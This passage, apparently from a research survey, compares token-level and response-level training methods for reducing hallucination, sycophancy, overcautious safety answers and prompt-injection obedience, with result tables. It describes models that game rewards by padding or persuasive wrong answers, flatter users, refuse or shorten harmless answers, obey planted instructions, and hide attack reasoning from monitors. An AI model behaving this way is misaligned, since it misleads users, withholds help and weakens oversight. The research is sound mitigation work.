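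*Fine-Grained Verifiers* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiSAO, a method that needs no human corrections. It uses the model's own image encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers and has learned to match images with text. The encoder scores how well each object word fits the image. For captions by LLaVA-1.5, false objects usually scored lower than real ones, but the scores of whole sentences barely distinguished the two. This makes sense, since "a cat and a dog on a sofa" still mostly matches a picture of a cat on a sofa.

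FiSAO rewards object words that score well above the average for real objects, penalises those that score well below the average for false ones, and ignores the rest. PPO training with these rewards reduced the share of captions with a false object from 54.3% to 39.9%, while PPO without them gave 55.3%. The gain depended heavily on the margin, which is how far a score must be from the average to count. The 39.9% rate came with a margin of 10, and margins of 5 and 20 gave 53.3% and 56.5%. POVID, a rival method that uses preference data made with GPT's help, reached 35.2% without token rewards. On a second model, InstructBLIP, FiSAO did better than POVID (42.2% against 51.5%).

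The comparison also depends on the scorer. An image encoder scores whole sentences poorly, but a stronger scorer might detect the missing dog and give a useful sentence-level score.

### Balancing rewards and penalties in text

BALTO applies the idea to answers based on documents. An evaluator model splits each answer into factual claims, checks them against the document, and finds the words that make a claim false. Each token in those words gets an advantage of −1. Tokens in true claims split a positive total of the same size as the negative total, and all other tokens get zero. If only the year were wrong in "It opened in 1899 in Paris", the year would get −1 and the words "in Paris" would get +0.5 each.

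Li and colleagues compared BALTO with two versions of GRPO, one using a pass-or-fail reward and the other using the share of correct claims as the reward. They also tested FSPO, which adjusts response-level advantages token by token. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on financial questions. Informativeness measures whether an answer keeps enough of the information in the untrained model's answer, and the last column is the product of the two scores.

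| Training | Answers with no false claim | Informativeness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 100 (reference) | 34.6 |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 90.2% | 39.1 | 35.3 |
| GRPO, share of claims correct | 91.7% | 51.1 | 46.9 |
| FSPO | 59.4% | 82.0 | 48.7 |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| BALTO, penalising whole false claims | 82.4% | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| BALTO, missing 20% of false tokens | 87.5% | 55.7 | 48.7 |
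| BALTO, labelling 20% of true tokens false | 76.5% | 43.4 | 33.2 |

A good response-level reward removed false claims almost as well as BALTO here. BALTO's main advantage was keeping more information in its answers. By contrast, on another benchmark, RAGTruth, a higher share of BALTO's answers had no false claims than the better GRPO version's (98.4% against 92.0%), but BALTO's answers were slightly less informative (71.1 against 73.8).

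The last two rows show that wrongly penalising true tokens does much more harm than missing false ones. BALTO did worse than either version of GRPO when a fifth of the true tokens were mislabelled. Real labels contain such errors too. When people checked 90 examples, only 81% of the claims the evaluator labelled false were actually false. BALTO's results already include that level of error, but a less accurate evaluator could remove BALTO's advantage.

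The researchers also argue that BALTO's updates are less noisy. They prove this for cases where four times the average of the squared number of false tokens is less than the answer's length in tokens. If 2.77% of tokens are false, this condition can hold only for answers of up to about 330 tokens. Longer answers may still benefit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Sycophancy in short clinical replies

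Sycophancy means agreeing with or pleasing a user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied it in Chinese dialogues that teach autistic children language and social skills. When a child says that excavators have wings, a therapist following the clinical method should correct the error and repeat the question. A sycophantic model instead agrees or follows the child to a new topic.

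GPT-4o marked the smallest sycophantic part of each of 503 sycophantic replies. The marked part averaged 43% of the characters, while only 2.77% of tokens in financial answers were false. Sycophancy was therefore much less concentrated than the false content, although the marked part was still only a few words because the replies were very short.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 to rewrite good replies as sycophantic ones and sycophantic replies as good ones, changing as little as possible. An expert then removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing. TD-DPO gives tokens in the rejected reply a weight of 2 if they differ from the chosen reply and 0.5 if they appear in both. Every token in the chosen reply has a weight of 1.

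Ordinary DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel on words that both replies share at the start. TD-DPO halves the downward push, so those words become more likely. It therefore concentrates the penalty on the edit and protects the shared text.

The table shows these effects separately for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SimPO is a response-level method, and OTPO weights tokens by how closely the two replies match in meaning. Repetition is the share of repeated four-token sequences.

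| Training after SFT on clinical dialogues | Replies without sycophancy | Tokens per reply | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 9.5 | 1.0% |
| SimPO | 77.5% | 7.9 | 0.4% |
| DPO | 86.8% | 17.8 | 4.1% |
| DPO, ignoring shared tokens in both replies | 87.9% | 9.3 | 0.5% |
| OTPO | 90.1% | 16.0 | 1.9% |
| TD-DPO's weights on both replies | 90.1% | 11.0 | 1.4% |
| TD-DPO's weights on the chosen reply only | 80.8% | 17.2 | 5.3% |
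| TD-DPO | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.3% |

Ignoring the shared tokens removed most of DPO's repetition but prevented sycophancy in only two more replies out of 182, so it helped mainly by avoiding damage to the model's fluency. TD-DPO prevented sycophancy in ten more replies than DPO, and some of that gain must come from treating the two replies differently. Giving every token of the rejected reply the same lower weight would show how much of the gain needs token-level information.

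DPO also made the model less likely to stop where a good reply ends, which helps explain the repetition. TD-DPO largely prevented this, probably because it weakens the penalty on the end token when both replies share it. SimPO's short, unrepetitive replies show that a response-level loss doesn't have to cause this problem.

TD-DPO's lead over DPO was larger on two other models, about ten percentage points for each, and a human expert's judgements gave similar results. But every test case contains a mistaken or off-topic remark by the child, so a model that always corrected the child would get a perfect score. On a separate dataset that also tests whether a model accepts correct suggestions, TD-DPO's accuracy was 73.5% and DPO's was 70.8%.

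Lai and colleagues also tested whether ConfPO, which trains only on the less likely tokens, picks the tokens that matter. They compared ConfPO's tokens with those that differed between the two replies and found an F1 score of 0.63, against 0.59 for the same number of tokens chosen at random. The differing tokens were less likely on average, but some had probabilities above 0.9, and ConfPO would usually leave those out of training. For this kind of fault, low probability is therefore a poor way to find the tokens that an edit would change.

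### When a safety teacher makes answers too short

Safety rules seem well suited to self-distillation. The self-teacher's extra information can be a constitution, a written set of safety principles. A constitution contains no answer to copy, so the model can't learn to cite a hidden solution.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, trained models that answer questions about images and found that the method still went wrong. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The first two columns are win rates against the original model, and the last two are from VLGuard, which tests both unsafe and safe requests.

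| Training | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Safety on VLGuard | Compliance with safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.4% | 95.0% |
| Self-distillation from the constitution | 64.5% | 25.0% | 91.7% | 96.6% |
| Outcome reward adjusted by a self-teacher (RLSD) | 66.9% | 21.0% | 93.4% | 96.6% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 50.7% | 95.1% | 51.8% |
| COPSD, token signal only | 77.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 94.8% |
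| COPSD, token signal and outcome reward | 84.2% | 75.3% | 86.3% | 97.1% |

After plain self-distillation, answers became shorter, less varied and more cautious. When asked how circus elephants are trained, the original model explained common methods and why they are abusive, while the trained model began by saying it couldn't help. But the trained model complied with nearly all the safe requests in VLGuard, so much of the lost helpfulness must come from less detailed answers rather than refusals.

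This happened because the self-teacher assigned higher probability to short, cautious text when given the constitution. The model picked up the same tendency by matching those probabilities. Wen and colleagues describe this with a simplified geometric model in which safety and detail are linked. If the link has a strength of −0.5, pushing a response away from danger reduces its detail half as fast as it reduces the risk. The derivation assumes the link, so it helps interpret the result but is not independent evidence for it.

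Their remedy, COPSD, fine-tunes the teacher before using it. The training data include the original model's answers to ordinary questions, with the constitution added to the prompt, so the teacher learns that safety rules don't require short answers. For safety questions, the teacher learns from safe answers that stronger models wrote and the original model rephrased at a normal length.

COPSD did better than GRPO on both win rates and preserved more of the model's other abilities. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, fell from 74.8% before training to 72.7% with token-only COPSD and to 57.3% with GRPO. GRPO was still safer on VLGuard and three other benchmarks, but it complied with only about half of VLGuard's safe requests. This low compliance was specific to certain models, and on InternVL-3.5-8B, GRPO complied with 97.1% of safe requests and had almost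 the same helpfulness win rate as COPSD.

The token-level signal doesn't explain the whole improvement, because COPSD's teacher also learned from stronger models' answers. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SFT alone raised the safety and helpfulness win rates to 74.5% and 83.9%, and COPSD raised them to 90.5% and 93.3%. Training the teacher for five passes over the data instead of two lowered COPSD's safety win rate on Qwen3-VL-4B from 77.8% to 55.7%.

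### Ignoring instructions planted in data

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or other document that a model reads for a user. The model may answer the user correctly and then follow the planted instructions. A single score for that response can't separate the good part from the bad part.

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher and shows it the same input without the planted instruction. The teacher then gives a low probability to text that obeys the attacker, but still gives a high one to text that answers the user. The difference in log-probability is the token's advantage. This avoids the problem with the safety constitution, because nothing in the clean input would make the teacher cautious.

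The study trained Qwen3.6-27B and compared SecOPD with two response-level defences, one based on DPO (Meta-SecAlign) and one on GRPO. In the adaptive attacks, an attacker model had learned to target a particular defence, with ten attempts per example. The tool-use test was unlike anything in the training data.

| Defence | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Tool-use attacks that succeed | Average usefulness, seven tests | Usefulness with tools |
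|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| DPO | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% |
| GRPO | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.1% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% | 90.7% |

The result for adaptive attacks is the largest safety gain from a token-level method in any of these experiments. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and SecOPD achieved it without lowering average usefulness. On unseen tool use, however, GRPO was safer, allowing about 7 successful attacks out of 949 compared with SecOPD's 45, but its usefulness dropped by ten points. SecOPD allowed only about seven fewer successful attacks than DPO there.

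The experiment doesn't show that granularity caused the improvement. SecOPD's teacher scores reflect how the model would have answered the clean input, while the GRPO judge's scores reflect only whether the response obeyed the attacker. DPO also used fixed pairs instead of new responses from the model being trained. Averaging SecOPD's token scores into one number per response would remove the granularity while keeping the teacher's information, but none of the four models in the comparison was trained this way.

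SecOPD may also make attacks harder to notice. It trains the model to reason as if the planted instruction weren't there, so its reasoning doesn't mention the attack. Peng and colleagues warn that this could weaken monitoring systems that look for such mentions.

### Faults with no bad token

Suppose a model summarises a drug trial and accurately reports every benefit but leaves out a serious side effect. A checker that looks for false claims finds none. BALTO then gives every token an advantage of zero, so training does nothing to correct the summary. Highlighting bad words wouldn't help either, because the fault is missing information that the reader needed.

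Training a model against false details can make it omit more true ones. On AMBER, a benchmark for image descriptions, LLaVA-1.6 mentioned 61.0% of the objects it should have, both before and after DPO, but only 57.8% after CHiP. Some of CHiP's reduction in false objects may therefore come from describing less. BALTO had a much larger effect on the smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of financial answers without false claims rose from 57.1% to 88.7%, but informativeness fell to 42.1, so the paper's combined score dropped from 57.1 before training to 37.3 after.

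A response-level reward has the same weakness if it measures only false claims. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward was even less informative than BALTO on those questions, at 23.3. The advantage of judging a whole response is that the judge can look for any fault, including an omission. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each whole response as factual or not and corrects preference pairs that favour the less factual response, without using token labels. A similar label could mark responses that leave out something important.

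Misleading emphasis is harder still, because an answer can mention the side effect but bury it under minor benefits, with every claim true and nothing missing. None of the experiments described here measured this. Sycophancy could take the same form in longer advice, if a model mentions only considerations that support the user's plan. The very short replies in the TD-DPO tests leave little room for this kind of sycophancy.

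A response can also help someone do harm even though each step in it may be ordinary. Marking bad words would miss the problem or penalise words that are fine elsewhere. A self-teacher is more likely to catch it, because its scores depend on the request. After a dangerous question, it could make "Sure" much less likely as the first word. The signal would still apply to one token, but it would reflect a judgement about the whole response likely to follow.

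### Are dense signals easier to exploit?

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward without doing what its developers wanted. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that every additional reward term gives the model something new to exploit. The argument is plausible, but the survey doesn't measure the effect.

One version of BALTO with unbalanced rewards gave every token in a true claim a fixed reward of 1. Informativeness rose to 77.4, but only 49.6% of the financial answers had no false claim. This reward favours adding claims even when that makes an error more likely. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, ten claims are all true 60% of the time and twenty only 36% of the time, yet the expected total reward for twenty is twice as high. BALTO's balanced rewards add up to zero whenever an answer mixes true and false claims, so adding more claims does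 not increase the total.

Removing the reward for true tokens instead lowered informativeness to 36.1, as one would expect if the model avoided penalties by making fewer claims. But the share of answers without false claims also fell, to 78.2%, which making fewer claims doesn't explain on its own.

Models can exploit whole-response rewards too. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which models trained on human feedback made wrong answers more persuasive or padded their responses. In coding experiments, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found no significant difference in hacking between partial credit for each test passed and a single reward for passing all of them. Neither reward judged individual tokens, however. These results suggest that what a reward leaves out matters more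 than how finely it divides the response.

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models. SecOPD's model has 27 billion parameters, and the others have between 4 and 13 billion. Lai and colleagues also tested a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, without further training, and it avoided sycophancy in only 56.0% of their clinical cases. None of these experiments tested a token-level remedy on a commercial model.
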